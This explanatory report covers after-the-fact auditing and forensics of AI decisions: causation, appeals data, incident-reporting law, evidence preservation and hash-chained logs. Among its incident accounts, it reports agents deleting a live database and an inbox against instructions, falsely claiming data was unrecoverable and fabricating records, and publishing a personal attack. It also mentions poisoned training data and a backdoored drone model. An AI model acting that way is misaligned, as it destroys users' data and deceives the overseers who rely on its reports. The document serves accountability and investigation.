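# Auditing AI decisions after the fact: evidence, simulation and responsibility

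## What it means to audit an AI decision after the fact

An after-the-fact audit is a human-led examination of a decision that an AI system has already made, such as refusing a loan, placing a patient low on a hospital waiting list, paying the wrong account or failing to brake a car. After someone objects or gets hurt, an auditor works backwards from the outcome. The audit produces findings that the person who complained, the company that ran the system, a regulator or a court can challenge.

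The auditor has four questions to answer. The first is what happened, including what information the system had, what it produced, and what it and the people around it then did. The second is which of those events, or which earlier choices in building and running the system, caused the outcome. The third is whether the decision was correct, or at least permissible, under the rules that applied to it. The fourth is who is responsible, meaning who has to compensate, put things right or accept a penalty.

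Auditing an AI decision raises separate questions about what happened, what caused the harm, whether the decision stands and who is liable, and each calls for different evidence. Records can establish the facts, including that an AI system produced the harmful output, but they do not settle the other questions by themselves. A finding on cause needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Whether the decision stands depends on the policy, contract or statute behind it, and liability depends on the law.

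### One crash, several answers

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds largely from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By design, the system did not perform emergency braking and relied on the human operator to step in. In-car video shows that until about one second before impact, the operator was looking down towards where she had put her phone.

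The NTSB named as the probable cause the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and the lack of an adequate remedy for "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's weak supervision of vehicle testing. The NTSB included the software's misclassification in its account of what happened but not in its statement of cause.

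The criminal outcome was different again. Fortune (2019) reported that a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in March 2019. The company had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The agency responsible for investigating a death can therefore find that a company contributed to it, even if prosecutors are unwilling to charge the company with a crime.

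This separation is deliberate. The procedural rules of the NTSB (2021) describe its investigations as fact-finding without adverse parties, not conducted "for the purpose of determining the rights, liabilities, or blame" of anyone. Even specialists can overlook the distinction. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) tested *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave over their lives, on the Tempe file and wrote that the investigators had determined the responsibility of both the developer and the safety driver, when strictly they had determined causes.

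An auditor may also have to judge whether the decision should stand. The question doesn't arise for the Tempe collision, which nobody can reverse, but it may be the only one that matters to a person refused a claim or a loan. Finding the cause of a refusal doesn't settle it, because a system can refuse for a bad reason when a good one existed. A system can also do harm while working exactly as its builders intended, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) says investigators should keep that possibility open alongside sabotage and malfunction.

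People who agree on the facts of an incident may still disagree about its cause. In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had several outages. Amazon acknowledged in a public statement that in one of them an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that the cause was "unrelated to AI" because the company's systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal document had at first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference had disappeared before the meeting the document was prepared for. The number of incidents that involved AI is a factual dispute, but for the one Amazon acknowledged, the sequence of events is agreed and the dispute is over which step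 to call the cause. The outdated wiki, the tool's inference, the engineer's trust in it and the missing safeguard may all have been necessary for the outage to happen as it did.

Amazon had already had much the same argument over an outage in December 2025. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, according to GeekWire, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes on its own, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". In its rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the harm that day depended on both the excessive permissions and the deletion they allowed.

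### Testing, monitoring and auditing

An after-the-fact audit examines one decision, made on a particular date and affecting a particular person. Testing before release instead estimates how a system will behave across many possible cases, and live monitoring checks a running system for signs of trouble, usually so that engineers can step in quickly. The system's general record does little to establish whether the audited decision was right. A system that gets 99 of 100 test cases right may still have made a mistake in this one, just as an unreliable system may have decided it correctly.

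Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the investigation of an AI decision after the fact as post-incident, evidentiary and access-constrained. It follows an incident, unlike monitoring or scrutiny before release. Its findings must survive a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute, so the investigator has to show that the evidence is intact and document who handled it, which ordinary debugging does not require. The investigator also rarely has access to the whole system, and may have anything from the model's internals to just a few inputs and outputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this work forensics and keep the word "auditing" for checks before release, whereas accountants have always used "audit" to mean a review of the past.

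The activities support one another. Monitoring produces most of the logs an auditor will read, and old test results can help show when a fault first appeared. Staeves and colleagues counted 30 AI-related items of evidence in the Tempe file. Most were company policies, procedures and audits, and only a few came from the car's sensors and software.

### Where the practice comes from

Auditing AI decisions after the fact derives partly from accident investigation. Aviation has long combined recorded data with structured ways of looking for causes beyond the last person to touch the controls. Its Human Factors Analysis and Classification System sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that preceded it, the supervision around it, and the organisation. Robotics researchers have borrowed both the flight recorder and the investigative method. *An Ethical Black Box for Social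 Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for a robot's equivalent of the flight data recorder, a device or software module that securely stores sensor readings, movements and control decisions. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident staged with volunteers, one of them wearing a powered exoskeleton. Volunteer investigators interviewed the witnesses and considered their testimony alongside the recorder's data to establish what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent a repetition.

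Auditing an AI decision after the fact also draws on digital forensics, the recovery and analysis of evidence from computers, which developed with court use in mind. Since 1993, US federal courts have judged expert methods by the Daubert guidelines, considering whether a method can be and has been tested, whether it has a known error rate, whether it has been published and peer reviewed, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. The error-rate criterion is difficult for AI. Staeves and colleagues observe that current techniques for explaining a model's output give results with unquantified uncertainty, which makes them hard to defend in court.

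In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, a paper for a 2020 workshop on AI safety, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) argued that AI safety research had concentrated on preventing failures. Some failures would happen anyway, they wrote, and someone would need tools to establish the causes in a legally acceptable form. They defined AI forensics as the scientific and legal tools, techniques and protocols for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems. An investigation would determine the sequence of events, whether malice was involved, which party was responsible, whether anyone could have prevented the failure, and where in the system it arose. The accompanying slides listed technical analysis (debugging and prevention) separately from the legal matters of liability, responsibility and crime.

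Schneider and Breitinger (2023), in *Towards AI forensics*, first posted in May 2020, ask a narrower question: did the AI system cause the incident, and why? They focus on systems that somebody has built or altered to do harm. In one of their scenarios, a drone filming a football match should follow the referee, but an attacker has trained its vision component to recognise one player by her shirt number, so that the drone can drop on her in what looks like an accident. The investigator can read values from the drone's memory but has no source code. Such an investigator can often hope to find circumstantial evidence, for example that the model reacts more strongly to images of the victim than comparable models do. Schneider and Breitinger therefore warn that the answer may not be a simple yes or no.

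The 2019 definition now looks too narrow. Staeves and colleagues point out that it covers only failures, so it leaves out an AI system that worked properly while being used to commit a crime. It would also leave out a refusal that looks lawful but that the affected person disputes, at least until someone has shown that something failed. On the step from facts to cause, Staeves and colleagues judged that investigators can already use established forensic techniques to determine what actions an AI system took, but that linking those actions to what a user had asked for requires techniques that do not yet exist. Their classification rests on expert judgement rather than measurement, but it fits the Amazon disputes rather well.

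Auditing AI decisions draws on accident investigation and forensics. Accident investigators look for ways to prevent the next crash, and forensic examiners look for evidence of who did what. Neither group reviews whether the decision itself should stand, so auditors have to take that practice from ordinary complaints and appeals.

"AI forensics" also often means using AI to help with forensic work, such as sorting seized files or spotting doctored images. Schneider and Breitinger call this "AI for digital forensics" and distinguish it from "digital forensics for AI". Only the latter concerns auditing an AI system's decisions.

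### Agents, traces and parties

Many of the systems now in question are AI agents, which are language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) connected to tools so that they can take actions as well as write text. To use a tool, the model issues a tool call, which is a request to other software, such as a database search or a payment. The result is added as text to the context window, which is the full text available to the model when it produces an output. The only other information available to the model is what it retained from training. A document in the company's archive that never entered the context window therefore had no direct effect on the output.

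The trace is the ordered record of the inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results from one run. It often also contains a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer or action.

Four parties recur. The developer builds the model or the AI system (EU law calls this party the "provider"). The deployer uses the system in its own work. The user gives it instructions. The affected person is someone the system made a decision about, or someone the decision harmed, and may never have used the system or known it existed. One company can fill several of these roles, as Amazon did with Kiro. Companies can also share the developer's role, with one training the model and another building the agent around it.

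### A refused insurance claim

In this invented example, a health insurer uses an AI agent to process claims. A claimant submits a form asking for 4,000 euros, and one of the answers is ambiguous. The agent retrieves an outdated policy document from the insurer's files, doesn't check its date, and drafts a refusal based on the old terms. An employee approves the refusal after 12 seconds, and the claimant complains.

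The software company that supplied the agent is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, the employee is the user and the claimant is the affected person.

Beyond the sequence of events, the auditor would want to know whether the document's date was in the context window, and whether the employee saw the form or only the draft. There are at least four possible causes, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a scheme that helps to sort them. It distinguishes system factors (training and design), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information available at the time) and cognitive errors, which are observable flaws in how an agent handles its inputs and actions. The term "cognitive" doesn't assume a human-like mind. The stale document and the ambiguous form are contextual factors. The unchecked date looks like a cognitive error, though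 if the search tool had removed the date, the fault would lie in the design. The 12-second approval doesn't fit well in any of the three categories, because the scheme covers the agent and its surroundings but not the person signing off, though it would fit under supervision in aviation's levels.

Whether the refusal stands depends on the policy in force when the claim arose. If that policy also excludes the treatment, the refusal may be correct even though the insurer's process was flawed. If it covers the treatment, the insurer owes the claimant 4,000 euros, and the claimant need not wait for anyone to work out whether the document, the form, the model or the employee caused the refusal. The law and the contract between the insurer and the software company determine how they then share the cost.

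## How cases reach an auditor, and who the auditor is

The refused insurance claim reaches an auditor because the claimant complains. It could also have reached one if the insurer had drawn it in a random sample of past decisions, if an automatic check had flagged the outdated policy document, or if someone had reported the refusal to a regulator as an incident. These routes pick up different kinds of error and lead to auditors with different powers.

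### Complaints and appeals

An affected person often knows something that no log contains, such as what they meant by an ambiguous answer on a form. But most people either don't notice the mistake or don't think challenging it is worth the effort.

Some of the best figures come from US health insurance. Insurers in Medicare Advantage (the privately run form of public insurance for older and disabled Americans) wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019, and at least partly won 80.7% of the appeals. The figures don't separate refusals that involved AI from the rest.

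The 80.7% success rate among appeals can't be applied to all refusals, because nobody reviewed the 88.5% that went unappealed. Successful appeals amount to about 9% of all refusals (0.115 × 0.807). If every successful appeal exposed a mistake, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if all the unappealed refusals were right, to about 98%, if they were all wrong. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, which would make the true rate lower than 80.7%, but some people with strong cases are too ill or too discouraged to try.

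Even the 9% isn't a firm minimum. As KFF notes, an insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor has sent a document that was missing the first time, so the original refusal may have been reasonable on the information available. Appeals also rarely reveal wrong approvals, because hardly anyone appeals against them.

The success rate also depends on how the appeal works. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans sold on the federal marketplace. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this may make insurers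 review the first appeal more carefully. Rates also varied among Medicare Advantage insurers, from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene.

The 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests at six insurers, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% isn't evidence of a trend. The 11.5% for 2024 is still the latest figure for how many people appeal, because the new rules don't require insurers to publish the number of appeals.

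Content moderation in the EU produces far more disputes. The Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, leave one up or suspend an account, first through the platform's complaint system and then before an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, finds that they reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million. YouTube reversed 9.6% and the clothing retailer SHEIN 93.5%, while Google Search published no outcomes for its 17.8 million complaints. As with the insurers, the figures mix human and automated decisions.

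Very few people go on to take their dispute to an independent body. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 that reached a decision.

Platforms lost 88% of the about 10,200 decisions that Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Dublin, made in the year to March 2026, but a large part of that figure probably reflects missing evidence. The body's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that in 72% of decisions the platform didn't supply the content, and the body found for the user by default. In the rest, the body reviewed the content, overturning the platform in 17% of all decisions and upholding it in 12%. Platforms therefore lost 59% of the decisions in which the body reviewed the content. They lost only 35% of the suspended-account cases in which it had the content, though there were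 fewer than 150 of these.

In the newest figures, which cover October 2025 to September 2026, the body received 43,000 disputes and overturned 74% of the decisions it could review, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Moderation may have got worse, but the mix of cases also changed. Fraud and scams became the largest category of eligible disputes from April 2026. In the earlier report, the body had sided with users in 36 of the 45 cases it reviewed about scam content that a platform had left up.

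Small changes in cost or convenience can affect who complains. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) describe the laboratory experiment that influenced the EU scheme. Complainants paid a fee that they got back only if they won, and platforms made more accurate decisions. In practice, all eleven certified bodies are free to users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan et al. say this rewards quantity over quality, though they work with platforms through an industry group and so have an interest in the matter. Still, a fee would clearly put off people with weak cases, so the success rate would rise even if platforms moderated exactly as before. Extra effort can deter complaints in the same way. Reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram used to take 11 to 20 clicks, and Meta has now promised to make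 the tool reachable in two, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

### Random samples and automatic flags

To estimate how often a system is wrong, an auditor has to draw cases at random, without waiting for anyone to object. Suppose 0.5% of an insurer's decisions are wrong. Each randomly drawn case then has a 99.5% chance of being right, and the chance that 600 of them are all right is 0.995^600, or about 5%. The sample therefore contains at least one error with probability

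1 − 0.995^600 ≈ 95%.

The calculation also works in reverse. If reviewers check n cases and find no errors, the highest error rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and that of 0.05 is close to −3, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a clean sample of 60 cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 5%, and after a clean sample of 600, about 0.5%. An insurer that decides 100,000 claims a year could therefore have a clean sample of 600 and still get about 500 claims wrong each year.

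This assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they miss half the errors in the sample, the chance of finding at least one in 600 cases falls from 95% to about 78%, and the insurer needs about 1,200 cases to restore the 95% chance. The sample must also come from the period in question, because cases from before a software update are poor evidence about decisions made after it.

Random sampling is an expensive way to find rare errors, since 600 reviews turn up three on average. An automatic flag can pick out suspicious cases instead, for example every refusal that relied on a document past its expiry date. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 decisions are wrong, and that the flag catches 80% of the wrong ones but also 2% of the right ones:

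| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Right | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,390 | 97,610 | 100,000 |

Only about one flagged case in six is a real error. The flag catches 80% of the errors and marks only 2% of the correct decisions, but correct decisions are so much more common that they make up most of the flagged cases. The flag is still very useful, because a reviewer would find 400 errors in the 2,390 flagged cases and only about 12 in the same number of random cases.

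The 100 errors that the flag misses are much harder to find. They make up about one in 976 unflagged cases, so a reviewer would have to check about 2,900 of these cases at random to have a 95% chance of finding one. But unless someone checks unflagged cases, nobody can know whether the flag catches 80% of errors or only 30%. A flag also finds only the kinds of error its designer anticipated. A check on document dates would have caught the error in the refused claim, but it would not catch a case where the agent had misread the claimant's form.

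Once an auditor understands one error, it can be much easier to find others like it. If the insurer's logs record which documents each run retrieved, a simple search will list every other claim the agent decided using the outdated policy, including claims from people who never complained.

### Incident reports

Someone can also report a harmful event to a body outside the company. Under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition, which Ezell and colleagues adopt, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including injury, property damage and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm, such as a near miss, is a "hazard".

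Reporting an incident doesn't mean that anyone will investigate it. Ezell and colleagues point out that existing incident databases are voluntary and usually lack sensitive material such as reasoning traces, so they do little to establish causes. AI Investigations, a website maintained by a security practitioner, covered three incidents involving AI agents as of its last review in June 2026. The maintainer had found no published formal investigation of any of them. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, wrongly claimed that nobody could restore it, and fabricated records. In February 2026 an agent built with the software OpenClaw deleted much of its user's inbox despite an instruction not to act. The usual explanation is that the software lost the instruction when it shortened the agent's earlier context, but this is the user's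 own reconstruction, which nobody else has examined. That month another OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project, and nobody has reliably identified who was running it.

Legislators have begun to make reporting compulsory. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A reasonable likelihood that the system caused the incident is enough to trigger the duty, so the provider can't wait for a full investigation. It may send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate. AI Investigations notes that the article doesn't specify a method for the investigation.

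It is less clear when Article 73 takes effect. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The proposed version of that law delayed Chapter III of the Act, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so a lawyer could argue that the reporting duty already applies. But the duty binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, so it probably has little practical force before December 2027. Under the amendments, providers must also send serious-incident reports to the Commission's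 AI Office for the systems it supervises, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Those include systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest online platforms.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign an EU code of practice, which has applied since August 2025. Those that sign agree to report serious incidents, including the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. While the code was still in draft, Ezell and colleagues observed that the EU had not described how to do such an analysis or what information to base it on.

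The American state laws target a few very large developers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One example of such an incident is a loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours instead of 15 days and sets fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the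 Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these laws is likely to bring the refused insurance claim to an auditor. The state laws deal with catastrophes. The EU's high-risk list includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, but it doesn't obviously cover claims handling. A wrong decision about 4,000 euros still reaches an auditor mainly through a complaint.

### Who carries out the audit

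The insurer's staff will usually look first. They can read the logs the same day and they know the policy, but they work for the company that would have to pay. The reference to AI that reportedly disappeared from Amazon's internal document illustrates this conflict of interest. The software company's engineers know more about the agent and may be able to examine or re-run it, but they also have an interest in finding that the fault lay in the insurer's document archive.

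A hired expert has no stake in the claim, but the client chooses the question, decides what the expert can see and often controls whether anyone else reads the answer. An auditor in this position should at least record what they asked for and didn't get. The annual audits in Illinois will give outside experts a regular role, but those audits examine a developer rather than a single decision.

A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, but the threat of a penalty makes companies careful about what they volunteer. A regulator with thousands of complaints also has to choose which ones to pursue.

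The EU's dispute bodies show how little an auditor can do without access. They are independent of the platforms and have trained reviewers, but they can't force a platform to hand anything over. Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content in the latest year and received two. The bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms either. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where some of them work. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in close to 90% of cases, and Meta did so in around 13%. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* summarises a study done for the Commission, which concluded in November 2026 that the mechanism works but needs improvements, including good-faith cooperation between the platforms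 and the bodies.

### Investigation without blame

In aviation, a standing board investigates accidents. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the International Civil Aviation Organization maintains, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and states must keep any proceedings over blame or liability separate. The reasoning is that a pilot or engineer who expects a lawsuit will say as little as possible, and investigators then lose the information they most need to prevent the next crash. For the same reason, Annex 13 restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings outside the investigation.

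Under US law, no part of an NTSB report on an accident may be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from that accident. The board applies this rule only to the report that contains its analysis and probable cause, so litigants can use its investigators' factual reports. If the Tempe case had gone to a civil trial, the jury could have learned from the factual reports when the car detected Elaine Herzberg, but it could not have read the board's conclusion that Uber's weak oversight contributed to her death. The family's lawyers would have had to prove that with their own experts.

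Several people have wanted a similar body for software. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board in a 2017 lecture at the Alan Turing Institute in London. The closest US attempt was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which from 2022 brought together officials and company experts to examine major hacking incidents. It was based on an executive order and had no power to compel evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools, and make them available to incident investigators on request. A safety board, if one existed, would get much of what it needed from these records. So far, the EU, California and New York have chosen to send incident reports to public authorities that also have other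 duties.

The main argument for a board is that many companies build on the same few models. An insurer, a bank and a hospital might each treat a failure as isolated, while a board that saw all three could trace them to one flaw. A board would also build expertise that a complaints department can't, and it could publish findings that competitors would learn from.

Aviation, however, has relatively few accidents, its recorders are standard, and investigators start from an event that nobody disputes. AI systems make millions of decisions a day, and often the first dispute is over whether anything went wrong. A board could investigate only a handful of cases. It might also be too slow, since the NTSB needed 20 months for the Tempe report, and a developer may replace a model several times in that period.

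Promising to protect people from blame could help a great deal when the important evidence is in the memory of engineers who knew about a fault and released the system anyway, but it gains little when the evidence is mostly in logs and model files, which a regulator can demand. Both kinds of evidence probably matter in serious incidents, which makes a board most useful for severe harms and for failures that recur across companies. It would be a poor remedy for the insurance claimant. A no-blame report might stop the agent from using outdated policies, but under a rule like the American one, the claimant couldn't use the report's conclusions to sue for damages.

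## What must be recorded and preserved

Anyone investigating the refused claim will depend on records that someone decided to keep before the claimant complained. The insurer's files almost certainly show that the 4,000-euro claim was refused, on what date, and which employee approved the refusal. Investigators need a much fuller record to find out what produced that decision.

### What the record should contain

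The most useful item is the assembled context window from when the model drafted the refusal. The software around the model builds it from the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the claimant's form and whatever the agent's searches returned. The software may shorten or drop parts when it joins these pieces, so separate copies of them aren't a full substitute. For example, only the assembled text would show that the software had removed the date from the policy document.

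The auditor also needs the model version and the sampling settings. A language model gives every possible next fragment of text a probability, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks less likely fragments, and a number called the seed fixes the series of random choices. Without knowing the temperature, the auditor can't tell whether the model would refuse this claim nearly every time or only occasionally.

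| Record | What it could settle in the refused claim |
|---|---|
| Assembled context window | Whether the policy document's date reached the model |
| Model version and sampling settings | Which model to test, and how far chance could have changed the outcome |
| Retrieved documents, as they stood that day | Which edition of the policy the agent used |
| Tool calls and results | Whether the search also returned a newer edition |
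| Permissions | Whether the agent could have sent the refusal without approval |
| Human approval | What the employee saw before approving |

Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the inputs and outputs of each component separately, so that an investigator can see which one lost a piece of information. They also recommend that companies keep details that a trace may not show, such as how the agent gained access to each tool and what state the tool was in before and after the run. Developers should keep a change log for each new model version, covering both the training and the surrounding software.

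A record of human approval can easily omit details an auditor needs. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the fields that compliance guides specify: the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data accessed, the operation, the result of any policy check and a timestamp. The system should write the entry when the event happens, because an entry reconstructed later is weaker evidence. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, when they need to show who the reviewer was, what that person had authority to decide and what would have triggered an intervention. The insurer's log may show that an employee clicked "approve" after 12 seconds, but unless it also shows what was on the screen, the auditor can't tell whether the employee ignored the ambiguous form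 or never saw it.

### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect evidence in an "order of volatility", starting with whatever will vanish soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order for AI systems with nine levels, from most to least volatile:

| Level | Evidence | Chance of recovering it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory: the model's intermediate calculations on specialised chips | Very low, since new work overwrites it within or between requests |
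| 2 | The assembled context window | Usually lost with the request unless something logged it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only if a capture was already running |
| 4 | The host computer's memory, including the agent software's running state | Possible in principle, but current tools read it poorly |
| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Usually good, if logging was on |
| 6 | The store of documents that the agent searches | Good, but the contents keep changing |
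| 7 | Saved traces and the agent's stored memory | Good where the software saves them |
| 8 | Model weights (the numbers that training produced) and saved earlier versions | Good for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and the history of how the model was made | Good, but usually only for the original developer |

The level a piece of evidence belongs to depends heavily on choices made in advance. If the insurer logs a context window, it moves from level 2 to level 5, and an auditor can read it months later. Anything in the first four levels that the insurer didn't log has probably gone by the time the claimant complains.

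The document store may then be the most urgent item. An insurer that learns about the outdated policy will want to delete it at once to protect other claimants, but this would destroy evidence, so it should copy the store first. The same conflict is more serious while an agent is still causing harm, because stopping the agent can erase its running state. The playbook from AI Investigations therefore recommends revoking the agent's credentials first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and killing the process only as a last resort.

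Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the evidence that best explains a cause is often the hardest for the harmed party to get. Volatile evidence usually exists only if the operator arranged to capture it, and stable evidence stays with the developer. In their invented example, an AI agent acting as a financial adviser starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer has white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals and training data, and traces the behaviour with high confidence to tampered training examples. The advisory firm has grey-box access, to logs and configuration, and can show with medium confidence that a suspicious document didn't cause the behaviour on its own. A regulator with black-box access, to inputs and outputs only, can show that the harmful pattern existed but can't tell whether the flaw was in the model or its inputs.

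This scheme rests on reasoning, and nobody has yet tested it on a body of real investigations. The imbalance is also greatest when the cause lies in training. In the refused claim, the key evidence is probably the context window and the document store, which the insurer controls. A court or regulator might therefore get most of what it needs from one company, although the claimant still has only a refusal letter.

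### Hashes and custody

An auditor who receives a log from the insurer needs some assurance that nobody has edited it. The usual tool is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files produce the same hash under a standard method such as SHA-256.

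A hash chain links the entries of a log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising what agents do, calculates each entry's hash from the hash before it, the entry's number and the entry's contents:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n)

With invented four-character hashes, the insurer's log might look like this:

| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
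|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim form received | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Policy retrieved, 2021 edition | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Refusal drafted | b94a | 20d7 |
| 4 | Employee approves | 20d7 | e583 |

Suppose someone later changes "2021" to "2025" in entry 2. Its hash is no longer b94a, so it doesn't match the hash recorded in entry 3, and a checking program reports a break. A person with full control of the log could recalculate entries 2, 3 and 4 so that everything matches again. The final hash would no longer be e583, but an auditor would notice only if the insurer had lodged e583 with someone else at the time.

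Removing entries from the end of the log is easier still. Without entry 4, the first three entries still form a valid chain, and no employee appears to have approved the refusal. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system with a log of this kind, explains that a shortened log is indistinguishable from one that was always short. A verifier therefore needs the last hash and the number of entries from an independent source.

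According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a matching hash supports only the conclusion that a file existed in a particular form by a particular time and hasn't changed since. If the agent's software originally wrote "2025 edition" by mistake, the hash chain preserves that mistake.

Hashes also support the chain of custody, the written history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. The insurer's engineer exports the trace, records the time and the file's hash, and sends the file to the auditor, who recalculates the hash on arrival and signs for it. Each later transfer adds a line to the record. If the hashes match, nobody altered the file after export. Whether the auditor can detect earlier changes depends on how the insurer kept its log.

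### Gaps in an unaltered log

A log can pass all of these checks and still omit the event that matters. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain flagged none of them in the log kept by the agent's own software, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The experiment was small and its cases were artificial, so it is weak evidence of detection rates in practice, but the reason for the difference is general. A hash chain protects whatever entries it receives, and leaving an event out of the log doesn't break the chain.

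It is much easier to prove from a log that an agent did something than that it didn't. Suppose an insurer's AI agent had no permission to open medical files. One authentic entry showing that it opened the claimant's file, together with a complete list of its permissions, proves a breach. A signed log with no such entry doesn't prove that the agent never opened the file, because the software may have failed to record the access. To prove it never did, the insurer would need an independent record of every access, such as one from the medical database. Some designers openly leave this problem aside. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) offers a guarantee that nobody can alter recorded events undetected, but lists completeness as a non-goal.

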